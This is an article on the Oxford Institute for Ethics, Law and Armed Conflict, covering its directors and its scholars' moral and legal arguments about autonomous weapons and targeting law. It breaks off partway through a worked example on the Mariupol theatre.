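# The Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict and its work on military AI

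## The institute, its directors and the place of AI in its work

The Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict (ELAC) is a research institute in the Blavatnik School of Government, the University of Oxford's school of public policy. It studies war, and its members are mainly philosophers, lawyers and political scientists. ELAC's stated aim is to strengthen "law, norms and institutions to restrain, regulate and prevent armed ...". Its scholars have written about armed drones, cyber operations and autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Most of the institute's work is not about AI. Much of it concerns international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, which governs how wars are fought. IHL applies to an attack whether or not software helped to plan it or carry it out.

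### Founding and hosts

ELAC began with a £455,000 grant to Jennifer Welsh, then a professor of international relations at Oxford. The grant came from the James Martin 21st Century School, an Oxford body that funds research across disciplines and is now called the Oxford Martin School. Welsh's co-applicants were the philosopher David Rodin and the lawyer Dapo Akande, as Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations reported in *Jennifer Welsh awarded funding from the James Martin 21st Century School*.

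The founders started from just war theory, the branch of moral philosophy concerned with when war is permissible and how it may be fought. They planned to look for "stress points" in the existing moral and legal rules and ask whether the rules there needed reform or replacement. Philosophers would develop new moral models, lawyers would work out how to turn ethical principles into effective international law, and political scientists would study the powers and limits of bodies such as the UN Security Council and NATO. Every three years the institute was to choose a "signature theme" and finish its work on it with a consensus statement of principles for changing the rules.

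The best-supported founding date for the institute is 2008. The Oxford Martin School's archived programme page, *Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict*, dates the programme to 2008–2013. Welsh presented the new institute in a showcase talk on 10 October 2008, which the school lists as *October 2008* (2008).

ELAC seems to have started in the Department of Politics and International Relations with funding from the Martin School. The original grant was for an institute inside the department, although the Blavatnik School of Government describes ELAC as founded at the Martin School and "previously housed" in the department, which suggests two successive homes. ELAC later moved to the Blavatnik School and kept its links with the law and philosophy faculties. The move had probably happened by the second half of 2021, because the Blavatnik School's list of ELAC people includes a visiting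 fellow for that period.

*Our People*, ELAC's staff list, lists Akande, Rodin and Welsh as co-founders. Rodin wrote *War and Self-Defense* (2002), a philosophical study of when states may fight to defend themselves, and has taught ethics to senior officers at the UK's Joint Services Command and Staff College. He also co-directed ELAC, according to *David Rodin*, a profile from Principia Advisory, the ethics consultancy he founded. Welsh has since moved to McGill University in Montreal and sits on ELAC's steering committee.

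The philosopher Henry Shue, who has written on torture, preventive war and the bombing of power stations, had close ties to this group. He and Rodin edited *Just and Unjust Warriors*, and in 2019 ELAC hosted a lecture in his honour by the Yale historian Samuel Moyn, according to Oxford Talks. But Shue does not appear among ELAC's co-founders. Merton College's *Professor Henry Shue* mentions an institute he co-founded in Maryland in 1976, but no founding post or directorship at ELAC.

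After 2013 the institute relied on other grants. One of the largest programmes in ELAC's descriptions of its past projects is the Individualisation of War, which it hosted jointly with the European University Institute in Florence. The programme ran from May 2014 to April 2019 on a European Research Council grant and studied the growing tendency to treat individuals, and not only states, as having rights and bearing blame in war. Akande also co-directed a programme on human rights for future generations, which the Martin School funded.

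### The directors

Akande has been co-director since 2009. He qualified as a lawyer in Nigeria, came to Oxford in 2004 after posts at Nottingham and Durham, and has held the Chichele Professorship of Public International Law since 2023. He works across international law, from boundary disputes to the law of armed conflict, and has appeared as counsel before the International Court of Justice, the UN court that settles legal disputes between states.

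His curriculum vitae, which the British government published as *Professor Dapo Akande* (2026), shows how he came into contact with military technology. Most of it was as an adviser on drones and cyber operations:

- In 2014 he advised the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions on a report about drones and targeted killing.
- In 2015 and 2016 he was one of the experts behind the second *Tallinn Manual*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations.
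- From 2015 to 2018 he was legal adviser to a British parliamentary group's inquiry into how the UK works with its partners on drones.
- From 2020 to 2022 he sat on the Ministry of Defence's AI Ethics Advisory Panel.

The last of these is the only entry that mentions AI. It was a personal appointment and not a project of the institute.

On 3 November 2026 the UN General Assembly and Security Council elected Akande to the International Court of Justice. Candidates need an absolute majority in both bodies. Akande won 129 votes in the Assembly and 11 of 15 in the Council in the first round, according to Eric Chan's *The 2026 ICJ Election* (2026) on EJIL: Talk!, a law blog of which Akande was a founding editor. Britain had been without a judge on the Court for almost a decade, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK judge takes on key role in upholding international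 law* (2026). Akande's nine-year term begins on 6 February 2027, as do the terms of the judges from France, Jordan, Singapore and Kenya, according to Anadolu Agency's *UN elects 5 judges to International Court of Justice for 9-year terms* (2026).

Judges of the Court may not hold another professional occupation, so Akande will probably have to give up the co-directorship. No successor appears on ELAC's home page or in its staff list, which still shows him as co-director.

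The other co-director is Janina Dill, who holds the Dame Louise Richardson Chair in Global Security at the Blavatnik School. She wrote a policy paper for ELAC in 2010 on applying the rule of proportionality in combat, and later taught at the London School of Economics from 2015 to 2017 and in Oxford's politics department until 2023. Dill works in both law and political science, writing about what the law requires of armed forces and testing whether legal and moral rules change what soldiers and the public think and do. ELAC's page *Janina Dill* says she also investigates how "technological developments", among other things, affect conduct in war, but it names no project on AI. She has discussed the subject in public, in an April 2024 video on the use of AI in armed conflict featured on Carnegie Council's page *Janina Dill*.

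Federica D'Alessandra, the deputy director, is a lawyer who specialises in preventing mass atrocities and bringing those responsible to court. She also founded and directs the Oxford Programme on International Peace and Security, which ELAC set up to study organised violence that falls short of armed conflict. Technology comes into her work mainly as a source of evidence. ELAC's page *Federica D'Alessandra* mentions two examples, neither of them about choosing targets: her contribution to the Berkeley Protocol, a set of standards for investigations that use openly available digital material, and a 2022 paper with Ross James Gildea on technological change and the UN's framework for analysing the risk of atrocities.

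### How much of the work concerns AI

The three projects on ELAC's home page are about subjects other than AI. One examines nuclear doctrine in light of legal developments over the last fifty years. Another is the Oxford Process, which ELAC started with Microsoft in May 2020 to clarify how international law applies to cyber operations. The third is about protecting civilian infrastructure in war.

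AI is most visible in ELAC's *Ethics, Law and Military Technology*, an outline of one of its research themes, although the outline does not use the term "artificial intelligence". The theme covers cyberwar, drones, autonomous weapons, state surveillance and the biological enhancement of soldiers, and one of its questions is whether states should ban "killer robots" by treaty. The two scholars named in the outline are Akande and Tom Simpson, a philosopher at the Blavatnik School who sits on ELAC's steering committee. The outline describes ELAC's work as "early engagement" with the ethics of autonomous weapons and with the law on armed drones.

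The programme was working on autonomous weapons well before large language models existed, when the debate was about robots and remote control. The Martin School's archive of the programme includes a talk by the political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus on whether the use of autonomous weapons could ever be ethically sound, and two more that he gave with Akande, on drone strikes and on "killing with computers". The archive also lists *Robo-Wars*, a 2014 policy paper on regulating robotic weapons.

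There is little sign that ELAC turned this early start into a standing programme. No current post on its staff list has AI in its title. Dill's recent grants are for work on nuclear deterrence (2022 to 2024) and cumulative civilian harm (2024 to 2027). She also co-leads a group of experts that ELAC and the International Committee of the Red Cross have convened on what counts as a military objective, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Janina Dill*. That question matters a good deal for targeting software, but it predates the software and does not depend on it. ELAC has no visible project, post or grant devoted to AI, though individual members may well be writing about it.

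Other parts of Oxford have projects and research posts on AI. The Oxford Internet Institute, a separate department, ran a project on AI in defence from June 2025 to February 2026, funded by the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the British defence ministry's research arm. In July 2025 its research group on digital ethics and defence technologies, led by Mariarosaria Taddeo, advertised for two full-time researchers on AI, ethics and national defence (*Researcher*, 2025). The Blavatnik School has a second institute that works on AI and law, the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice under Philippa Webb, which focuses on human rights and access to justice rather than the conduct of war. The School has advertised five research posts there.

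### The rules of targeting and two kinds of system

ELAC's scholars contribute to the debate on military AI mostly through their understanding of the rules that an attack must satisfy. A single strike is enough to show how they work.

Suppose an army learns that its enemy is storing artillery shells in a warehouse next to a block of flats. The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. A warehouse is normally a civilian building, but this one has become a military objective because storing the shells there contributes to the enemy's fighting and destroying them would bring a definite military advantage. The flats remain protected, so the army may not aim at them.

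An explosion would still kill people in the flats, and the law does not forbid all such deaths. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts made before the attack. If the planners expect twenty residents to die, they have to decide whether destroying the enemy's shells justifies those deaths, and the law gives no formula for weighing one against the other. An attack that turns out worse than anyone could reasonably have expected does not break the rule for that reason alone.

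The rule of precautions requires the army to do what is feasible to verify the target and reduce the harm to civilians. It must check that the shells are still there. If the residents are out during the day, it should attack then, and if a smaller bomb would destroy the store just as well, it should use that one. Even if the original plan would have passed the proportionality test with twenty expected deaths, the army must still avoid ten of them if it feasibly can.

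These rules bind both sides equally, whichever started the war. Just war theorists disagree about whether morality also treats both sides equally. Jeff McMahan, a moral philosopher on ELAC's steering committee, argued in *Killing in War* (2009) that soldiers who fight for an unjust cause generally have no moral right to kill the soldiers who resist them. On that view, a lawful strike on the warehouse could still be morally wrong because the attackers' cause was unjust.

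The army can use software in this strike in two ways. In the first, a program combines drone footage with intercepted messages and marks the warehouse as a probable ammunition store. An officer reads the recommendation and decides whether to attack. This program is a decision-support system, which analyses data and recommends targets or actions to the people who decide. In the second, the army launches an armed drone with instructions to search the district for two hours and destroy any lorry that matches the profile of an ammunition carrier. The drone finds a lorry outside the warehouse and attacks it. This drone is an autonomous weapon. A commander approved the area, the time and the type of target, but no person selected the specific lorry.

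The officer and the commander make their legal judgements at different times. After receiving the recommendation, the officer can still count the flats, ask for another look or wait for the morning. The commander who launches the drone has to judge distinction and proportionality in advance, for a lorry whose position and surroundings are not yet known. The likely failures also differ. An officer who receives many recommendations may start approving them with hardly a glance, while the drone may encounter a situation that nobody foresaw. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026), a paper on military AI, makes the general point that criticisms of one type of system will not always apply to another, and asks researchers and policy-makers to state exactly which system they mean.

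The diplomatic debate has focused on autonomous weapons. States have discussed them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts particular arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Much of the argument there has concerned "meaningful human control", the disputed idea that people must keep some substantial control over each use of force. An officer's signature on a recommendation satisfies a weak version of that idea, but a stronger version would also require that the officer had the time and information to refuse.

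## Moral arguments about autonomous weapons

Philosophers at or associated with ELAC have disagreed about whether an army may ever use an autonomous weapon. Most of them argue within just war theory, in which each person has rights that saving lives elsewhere does not automatically outweigh, so for them, showing that a weapon would reduce deaths does not settle the matter.

### McMahan and the unjust soldier

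McMahan was White's Professor of Moral Philosophy at Oxford from 2014 to 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Jeff McMahan*. He rejects the traditional view that soldiers on both sides may kill each other. In *Killing in War*, he extends the ordinary morality of self-defence, in which people who pose an unjust threat lose their right not to be attacked. A bank robber who fires at a guard loses that right, while the guard keeps it even when he fires back. Likewise, soldiers who resist an unjust invasion have done nothing to lose their right to life, so the invaders wrong them by killing them.

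McMahan seems to have written little about machines. His list of publications up to 2019 has one title on unmanned weapons, a foreword to the essay collection *Killing by Remote Control* (2013). Other philosophers cite the foreword for the worry that such weapons weaken a check on unjust wars, because a government that needs fewer soldiers has less to fear from soldiers who refuse to fight. McMahan's theory also implies that a state fighting for an unjust cause would wrong every soldier it killed, even if its weapon never mistook a civilian for a soldier. The same would be true if the state used a rifle, so the theory leaves open whether autonomy itself makes a moral difference.

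### Sparrow's argument from responsibility

The best-known argument that it does comes from Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft run by an advanced AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine understood the situation and had a reason to attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks who should face it here, and rejects each candidate:

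- **The designers** built the machine to learn from experience and act in ways they could not predict, so its choice was beyond their control.
- **The commander** did not order the massacre. Commanders answer for what their subordinates do under orders, but not for a subordinate's decision to disobey.
- **The machine** is not a fit target for punishment unless it can suffer. If it could suffer, it would probably be a moral agent whose life mattered, and sending it to war in place of a human would save nothing.

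Sparrow then adds the moral premise that an army fights justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He thinks this is the least that respect for an enemy requires, and that people are entitled to know who killed their relatives and why. War crimes trials would also become impossible if nobody could be held responsible. He accepts that accidents sometimes leave nobody to blame, but he objects to weapons that would typically have this result.

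The argument applies only to machines that form and revise their own aims. Sparrow says that a missile that merely finds its own way to a target raises no new moral question. He accepts that human approval of each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects the speed of combat to remove people from the decision.

Philosophers often call the problem a "responsibility gap", a term from Andreas Matthias. Heather Roff has also applied the term to autonomous weapons. Oxford's Changing Character of War Program introduced her as a senior research fellow at ELAC in a podcast on the morality of these weapons.

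Several replies try to close the responsibility gap. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance. That would give a court someone to punish, but Sparrow could answer that punishing a volunteer is still unfair. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, locates responsibility in the chain of command, where many people already share it for what an army does. Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, denies that autonomous weapons are morally problematic in principle.

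### Simpson and Müller's reply

The most developed reply from ELAC's circle is *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015), by Thomas Simpson of the Blavatnik School and Vincent Müller of Anatolia College in Greece. Neither gave an ELAC affiliation, although they thank Dill, McMahan and Leveringhaus for comments.

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin had already defended autonomous weapons by arguing that they could save lives overall. Simpson and Müller avoid this argument because Sparrow, like other just war theorists, does not accept that saving more lives justifies wronging an individual. They try to answer him using premises he accepts.

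Simpson and Müller begin with child soldiers, whom Sparrow compares to nearly autonomous machines because neither is fully responsible for its acts. They reply that this leaves no gap in responsibility. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is responsible for the killings those children carried out, and a commander who sends out a machine that is not competent to choose targets is likewise responsible for the people it kills.

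Simpson and Müller then compare simpler machines, whose programmers have fixed their goals, to bridges. A bridge has to meet a certain standard of reliability, which they call the "tolerance level", but nobody requires that it never fail. If a seven-tonne lorry brings down a bridge marked for five tonnes, the driver is to blame. If a bridge collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if the bridge met the standard and a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, the deaths may be nobody's fault.

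Under Simpson and Müller's proposal, the government would set the standard for a weapon, engineers would build to it, and commanders would use the weapon only in the conditions the standard covers. Each would be to blame for failing in that duty. If they all did their duty and the weapon still killed a civilian, nobody might be to blame, although someone might owe compensation. Simpson and Müller accept this gap in blame but deny that it makes the weapon impermissible. The attack infringed the civilian's right not to be attacked, but on their view an infringement is unjust only if those responsible ought to have prevented it.

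This works only if morality allows a standard short of perfection. A serious objection is that the civilians have not agreed to the risk, and the attacker has moved danger from its own soldiers onto them. To test this objection, Simpson and Müller use the philosopher James Lenman's "Precaution Thesis", which requires anyone who imposes a risk to take reasonable precautions for each person affected, and to be able to justify the risk to each of them.

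Lenman imagines 20 million people who each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of death, which means 40 expected deaths. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another cuts the risk for 19 million people to 1 in 19 million but raises it fivefold for the other million, leaving 11 expected deaths. The second policy saves more lives, but the million people at higher risk could reasonably object to it.

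Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons need not be like the second policy, because civilians in a war zone are already in danger from human soldiers. If a civilian's risk of wrongful death is lower with a force that includes autonomous weapons than with an all-human force, civilians gain from the change, even though the attacker's soldiers gain more. Sharing the reduction in risk equally would be fairer, but it is impossible because the machines take only the soldiers out of danger. Refusing the weapons because the gains are unequal would keep civilians at the higher risk.

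They conclude that a weapon must expose civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and that this risk must be as low as technologically feasible.

The duty to regulate autonomous weapons arises because civilians cannot consent to them or inspect them. Nor can anyone judge from a single incident whether a weapon is acceptably safe. One patient's hallucinations do not show whether the malaria drug mefloquine is acceptably safe, because that depends on how many other patients have them. In the same way, one wrongful killing by a robot does not show whether that model is acceptably safe, so a public authority has to test each model before licensing it.

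### A worked example

The following figures are invented. An army plans 1,000 raids in a region where 100,000 civilians live. It can send human soldiers, Weapon A or Weapon B. Each error kills one civilian. The number of enemy soldiers killed is the same in every case, so the table omits that number.

| | Human soldiers | Weapon A | Weapon B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raids that kill a civilian by mistake | 2% | 3% | 1% |
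| Civilian deaths | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Deaths among the attacker's soldiers | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 10 |
| Average risk to each civilian | 2 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Weapon A cuts total deaths by more than half, so someone who only counted lives would choose it over human soldiers. Simpson and Müller would forbid it because it saves 50 soldiers by killing 10 more civilians. They reject what McMahan calls the "priority of combatants", the idea that an army may increase the danger to the other side's civilians to protect its own soldiers. Weapon B meets their first condition, but the army would still have to fit a better sensor if one could feasibly halve the weapon's errors.

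An average can hide a higher risk to some people, however. Suppose all ten of Weapon B's victims live in one valley of 10,000 people, where it mistakes farm machinery for armoured vehicles. Each resident's risk is then 10 in 10,000, five times the risk from human soldiers if the soldiers' errors were spread evenly. The Precaution Thesis requires a justification to each person, so a regulator who accepted it would have to assess the valley separately.

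In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) objects to using human soldiers as the standard of comparison. He points out that a soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse this by saying that other soldiers kill three. He also doubts that civilians' preference for the safer weapon counts as real consent, since the attacker created both of the threats they are choosing between. The objection is strongest when the attacker should not be there. If the war is just and will go ahead anyway, it is harder to see why civilians should prefer the more dangerous force.

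Simpson and Müller concede that weapons which spare a country's soldiers could make it too willing to fight. In that case, civilians might have had peace without the weapons, and comparing the weapons with human soldiers would understate the harm to those civilians. Simpson and Müller present their conditions as necessary for using such weapons, not as sufficient.

### Two policy papers from 2014

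Simpson and Müller had already turned their argument into advice for the CCW meeting of November 2014. Their memo, the Blavatnik School of Government's *Killer Robots* (2014), carries a note that its views are not necessarily the School's. It opposes a ban and makes five recommendations:

1. Set up an international agency for technical standards, to specify how reliably these weapons must comply with distinction and proportionality.
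2. Set up national bodies to adopt those standards and license the weapons.
3. Extend war crimes law to the illegitimate use of autonomous weapons, including the distribution of weapons that do not meet the standards. Manufacturers could then be guilty of war crimes.
4. Permit distribution only when the weapons perform better than humans, so that civilians face less risk.
5. Permit their use for killing only when there is a compelling military reason.

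The fifth recommendation fills a gap in the article, which mostly compares autonomous weapons with all-human forces. Remote-controlled aircraft also keep soldiers out of danger, while a person still chooses the targets. Simpson and Müller therefore ask what autonomy adds. They accept three answers: the fighting is too fast for people, there are too many machines for people to control, or the communication link may fail.

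*Robo-Wars*, the Oxford Martin School's policy paper, has closer ties to ELAC. Alex Leveringhaus was a James Martin Fellow there, in a joint post with Delft University of Technology, Gilles Giacca was a research associate, and Akande was the paper's legal consultant. Leveringhaus and Giacca, in *Robo-Wars*, sort robotic weapons by the operator's part in finding, choosing and attacking a target:

- **In the loop:** an operator directly controls the central steps, as with a remotely piloted drone.
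- **On the loop:** the weapon can carry out every step itself, but an operator stands by and can override it.
- **Out of the loop:** the weapon carries out every step and no operator is standing by.

They consider three policies: relying on existing law, a ban, and the moratorium that the UN Special Rapporteur Christof Heyns proposed in 2013. They see merit in each but adopt none. Existing law does not deal with an arms race or with weaker enemies who turn to attacks on civilians. Under a ban, future weapons would be hard to distinguish from the automated missile defences that states already use. A moratorium might win over both camps, but its supporters had been vague about what it was meant to clarify.

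Leveringhaus and Giacca propose regulating autonomous weapons case by case rather than endorsing or condemning them all. They advise states to check for legal and ethical compliance throughout design, and to study risks such as hacking. In their view, manufacturers and armed forces should ensure that an operator can override the weapon at any stage and that identifiable people answer for its use. States and their armed forces should agree where and for what purposes they may use each weapon. Leveringhaus and Giacca also suggest "black boxes" that record what a weapon did, and say that autonomous weapons should not be used directly against humans.

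Both papers oppose a general ban, but they disagree about whether a submarine that has lost contact with its base should be allowed to attack. Simpson and Müller treat lost contact as a good reason to let the machine decide. Leveringhaus and Giacca want an operator who can always intervene and say that genuine out-of-the-loop systems are "not desirable", so on their advice the submarine should not attack.

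### Leveringhaus on the ability not to kill

*Robo-Wars* includes a short passage about soldiers who could not bring themselves to fire. Leveringhaus, a political philosopher, later developed the idea into an "Argument from Human Agency". In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022), he argues that human agency in war includes the ability to refuse an order to kill. A soldier with an enemy in the gunsights may feel pity and hold fire, but an autonomous weapon that has picked a target will attack it, and nobody can revise the decision to kill once the weapon is on its way.

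Leveringhaus argues that it can be better not to kill an enemy soldier even when killing is permissible, and that something is lost when no one can make that choice. He does not claim that the soldier has a right to this mercy. Combatants may lawfully kill each other, and on the traditional view they do each other no wrong.

Weapons that act at a distance are a difficult test for this argument. NATO's bomber pilots over Kosovo flew at 15,000 feet and never saw the people they killed. Leveringhaus answers that each pilot still had to decide whether to release the bomb. But a commander also has to decide whether to launch an autonomous weapon, and no one can call back an artillery shell after firing it. In all three cases, a person makes a final decision, and after that no one can change it.

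The more important differences are how long that period lasts and how much the person knew when it began. A shell lands within a minute or so, on a place the gunner has chosen. An autonomous drone may search for two hours, and a soldier it attacks could have thrown away his rifle in that time. A landmine may stay active for years. The argument therefore supports limits on how long a weapon operates without supervision better than it supports treating autonomous weapons as a separate category, and it counts against landmines too. Leveringhaus accepts part of this, saying that many established weapons are more problematic than people assume if operators have almost no real chance to override them. Lawyers face a similar question when they argue about meaningful human control.

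Leaving people free to disobey also has a drawback, because a soldier who can refuse to kill can also kill without orders. Leveringhaus mentions, for a different purpose, Staff Sergeant Robert Bales, who left his base in Afghanistan without permission and was later charged with murdering seventeen civilians. Leveringhaus accepts that saving enough lives could outweigh the loss of human agency, and puts the burden of proof on those who want the weapons.

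In the same chapter he rejects the responsibility gap, arguing that people who launch a weapon they know to be unpredictable are responsible for taking that risk. He therefore gives more weight to recklessness than to mercy. For example, an autonomous submarine might mistake a refugee boat for a warship, and its owners might be unable to switch it off when the war ends. He concludes that using autonomous weapons is reckless with few exceptions, such as in extremely remote places, but that the weapons are not "morally repugnant" in themselves.

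### Sparrow's argument from respect

By 2016 Sparrow had moved to a different argument. He conceded that autonomous weapons might distinguish targets reliably in narrow settings, such as attacks on submarines or tanks, and asked whether anything would still be wrong with them. His answer drew on Thomas Nagel, who held that even in war we must treat an enemy as a person and not merely an obstacle. If a machine decides whom to kill, no human has taken any attitude to the victim.

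Sparrow sees a difficulty with this, because a robot that is not a moral agent may be only a tool, in which case the officer who launched it does the killing. That officer does not know who will die, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away.

Sparrow therefore considers what the choice of weapon expresses. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead person no suffering, yet it is a war crime because it shows contempt for their humanity. Shared conventions partly determine what counts as contempt, and Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to letting robots kill. He takes this as evidence that most people regard being killed by a robot as degrading. He admits that a case based on convention is "(much) weaker" than critics of the weapons might like, but thinks it is strong enough to justify a treaty banning them.

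Simpson and Müller had anticipated this argument. They expect the horror to fade as robots become familiar, much as shoppers got used to self-checkout machines, and point out that few people now consider artillery disrespectful. Sparrow can reply that a convention still binds people while it lasts, but his case for a permanent ban would weaken if public opinion changed. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a response in the journal that published Sparrow's article, argues that the difference between autonomous and accepted weapons is illusory. This seems right about cruise missiles and mines, although someone who shares Sparrow's unease could conclude that those weapons are disrespectful too.

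### What depends on the technology

Moral argument can establish what an autonomous weapon would have to achieve. If Simpson and Müller are right, it need not be perfect, but reducing total deaths is not enough. Testing is needed to find out whether any weapon has a low enough r2. Simpson and Müller call this question "deep and difficult", and report that Arkin expected robots to do better than soldiers, while the computer scientist Noel Sharkey expected the opposite.

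The doubts in these works about machine perception are also claims about technology, and some are old. Leveringhaus and Giacca thought in 2014 that a machine was highly unlikely to tell one category of person from another in war, and Leveringhaus still doubted it in 2022, but neither judgement establishes what current systems can do. There was more agreement about identifying military equipment. Simpson and Müller expected that weapons would soon recognise armoured vehicles by their heat and shape, and Leveringhaus also thought tanks, submarines and radar stations much easier to identify than people. Success against tanks in a desert would still be little evidence of how a weapon would perform against infantry in a city.

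Sparrow's first argument depends instead on whether the machine has aims of its own. Leveringhaus's worry about recklessness depends on how predictable the weapon is and whether its operators can regain control. Better engineering could resolve that worry, but it would not show how much mercy matters.

Some recent discussion has moved to software that advises people. Software Engineering Daily's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), an interview with the law professor Yuval Shany, opens by noting that militaries now use decision-support systems to identify targets and assess proportionality. Schwarz (2025), in *On the new demise of ethics*, complains more broadly that ethics "has taken a leave of absence" as AI becomes basic military infrastructure.

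The older arguments apply to such software only in part. An officer who approves a recommendation could have refused it and can take the blame, so in principle neither Sparrow's responsibility gap nor Leveringhaus's loss of agency arises. Both could return if the approval is only a formality. Simpson and Müller's test applies more easily, since one can compare how safe civilians are when officers use the software and when they do not, but this comparison requires evidence from actual strikes.

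## Legal analysis of autonomous weapons, drones and cyber operations

States agree that IHL applies to autonomous weapons, but not on everything it requires. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2023) described the interpretation of IHL rules as "in some respects, unclear or disputed". Tsvetelina van Benthem, a lawyer at ELAC, works on one of the disputed areas, how the law applies when an army hits people it did not mean to attack. She wrote her doctorate on accidents and mistakes in war under Akande's supervision, according to *Tsvetelina van Benthem*, an Oxford University Law Faculty profile from her time as a doctoral student and ELAC research officer.

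On 22 June 2023 van Benthem gave evidence to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee, alongside General Sir Chris Deverell, a former head of the UK's Joint Forces Command. The transcript, *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), lists her as a doctoral candidate at Oxford and does not mention ELAC, so her answers are best read as her own views.

### Is there a rule of human control?

Lord Houghton asked both witnesses whether people would have to keep some effective control over AI weapons. Van Benthem answered that "human control", "autonomy" and "artificial intelligence" are not terms in the law of armed conflict. She said the law consists of specific obligations, which require different kinds of judgement. She advised the committee to examine those obligations separately rather than look for an overarching requirement of human control "that may not exist".

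A lawyer assessing a drone that searches a district for ammunition lorries would ask whether its sensors can tell an ammunition lorry from one carrying grain (distinction), how many civilians might be near any lorry it finds (proportionality), and whether the army could feasibly have checked the district again before the launch (precautions). Depending on the answers, the law might require constant supervision in a city and very little in an empty desert, whereas a general rule of human control could require the same supervision in both places.

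Van Benthem also doubted that people who call for "meaningful human control" all mean the same thing. Some think it is enough to set the weapon's limits during programming and train the people who use it. Others want its behaviour to be explainable throughout, or want limits on where and how long it operates. The strictest version requires direct human input before each use of force. Lord Fairfax asked whether Britain would limit itself by promising meaningful human control even when a weapon could comply with IHL without it. On van Benthem's account, that depends on the version, since the strictest would add to what IHL requires. She did not predict whether states would gradually read the idea into IHL or abandon it as unworkable.

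Deverell agreed that IHL does not explicitly require human control. He thought armies needed it for now because machines make mistakes, but he could imagine a weapon that always identified its target correctly and struck lawfully. His reason would not apply to that weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), who defend meaningful human control, give it two further purposes: to keep someone accountable and to ensure that a moral agent makes decisions affecting people's lives. The second purpose would still apply to such a weapon, but it resembles Sparrow's moral objections, and a lawyer would still have to show that IHL includes it.

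The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions all "presuppose context-specific human judgement". In its view, people must decide whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that decision to a machine. Before launching an autonomous weapon, a commander must therefore assess every strike it could make, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings.

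The ICRC and van Benthem both start from specific obligations, so their positions are closer than they first appear. They would differ most over a weapon that made fewer errors than any officer. In the ICRC's view, the commander must still have judged the possible strikes, however good the machine is, but van Benthem did not go that far in her evidence.

### Mistakes, recklessness and doubt

Nobody disputes that deliberately attacking civilians is illegal with any weapon, autonomous or not. Unintended attacks are harder cases. Van Benthem (2024), by then a postdoctoral fellow at ELAC, discussed them in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*. She points out that a rifle bullet is also beyond anyone's control once fired, but the shooter knows what affects its path, such as air resistance and muzzle velocity, while a commander may not know what affects an AI system's choice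 of target.

Van Benthem objects to treating such cases as mere accidents, a term with no legal consequences under IHL. She cites the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz in 2015 and the drone strike that killed civilians in Kabul in August 2021. She traces them to faulty intelligence, flawed procedures, cognitive biases or a mix of these. But IHL does not make an army liable for every civilian it kills. Lawyers judge a decision by the information reasonably available when it was made.

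She told the Lords that states had not settled whether the ban on attacking civilians covers only intentional attacks or reckless ones too. She thinks a breach does not require intention. On what she calls the narrow interpretation, attackers also breach the ban if they are reckless, meaning that they know the target may be civilian and attack anyway. On the broad interpretation, negligence is enough, so attackers breach the ban if they had no doubts about the target but should have had them.

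Suppose the drone destroys a lorry full of grain and kills the driver. The commander did not intend to attack a civilian. Whether the attack breached the ban depends on what the commander knew and on which interpretation is correct:

| What the commander knew | Intention required | Recklessness enough | Negligence enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had read tests showing that the drone confuses grain lorries with ammunition lorries | No breach | Breach | Breach |
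| Had not read the tests, but should have | No breach | No breach | Breach |
| Had read thorough tests that showed no such problem | No breach | No breach | No breach |

The commander in the second row is better off than the one in the first because they did not read the tests. A recklessness standard therefore gives an army some reason to keep its commanders ignorant. The negligence standard removes that reason, which is a strong argument for it when few users understand how a weapon works. Other rules, including the duty to take precautions, may still apply in all three cases.

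Lord Browne asked why IHL should treat intention and recklessness differently when, he said, either can make a homicide murder. Van Benthem replied that domestic criminal law judges individuals, while IHL places obligations on the parties to a conflict. States have written different mental standards into different international rules, and some rules have none.

A related problem is how to apply the presumption that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. Van Benthem asked what "doubt" means and how certain an attacker has to be. A soldier can apply the presumption without quantifying doubt, but an engineer may have to set a numerical threshold. If software estimates an 80 per cent chance that a lorry is military, it is unclear whether the remaining 20 per cent counts as doubt. Van Benthem said that the obligation is the same in slow and fast operations, although what it requires in practice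 depends on the circumstances.

Her worked example is based on the Russian bombing of the Mariupol theatre in 2022. Ukrainians had written the Russian word for "children" at the front and back entrances to deter an attack. Van Benthem imagines that an autonomous weapon carried out the bombing, and asks four things:

1. Would the sensors detect the sign?
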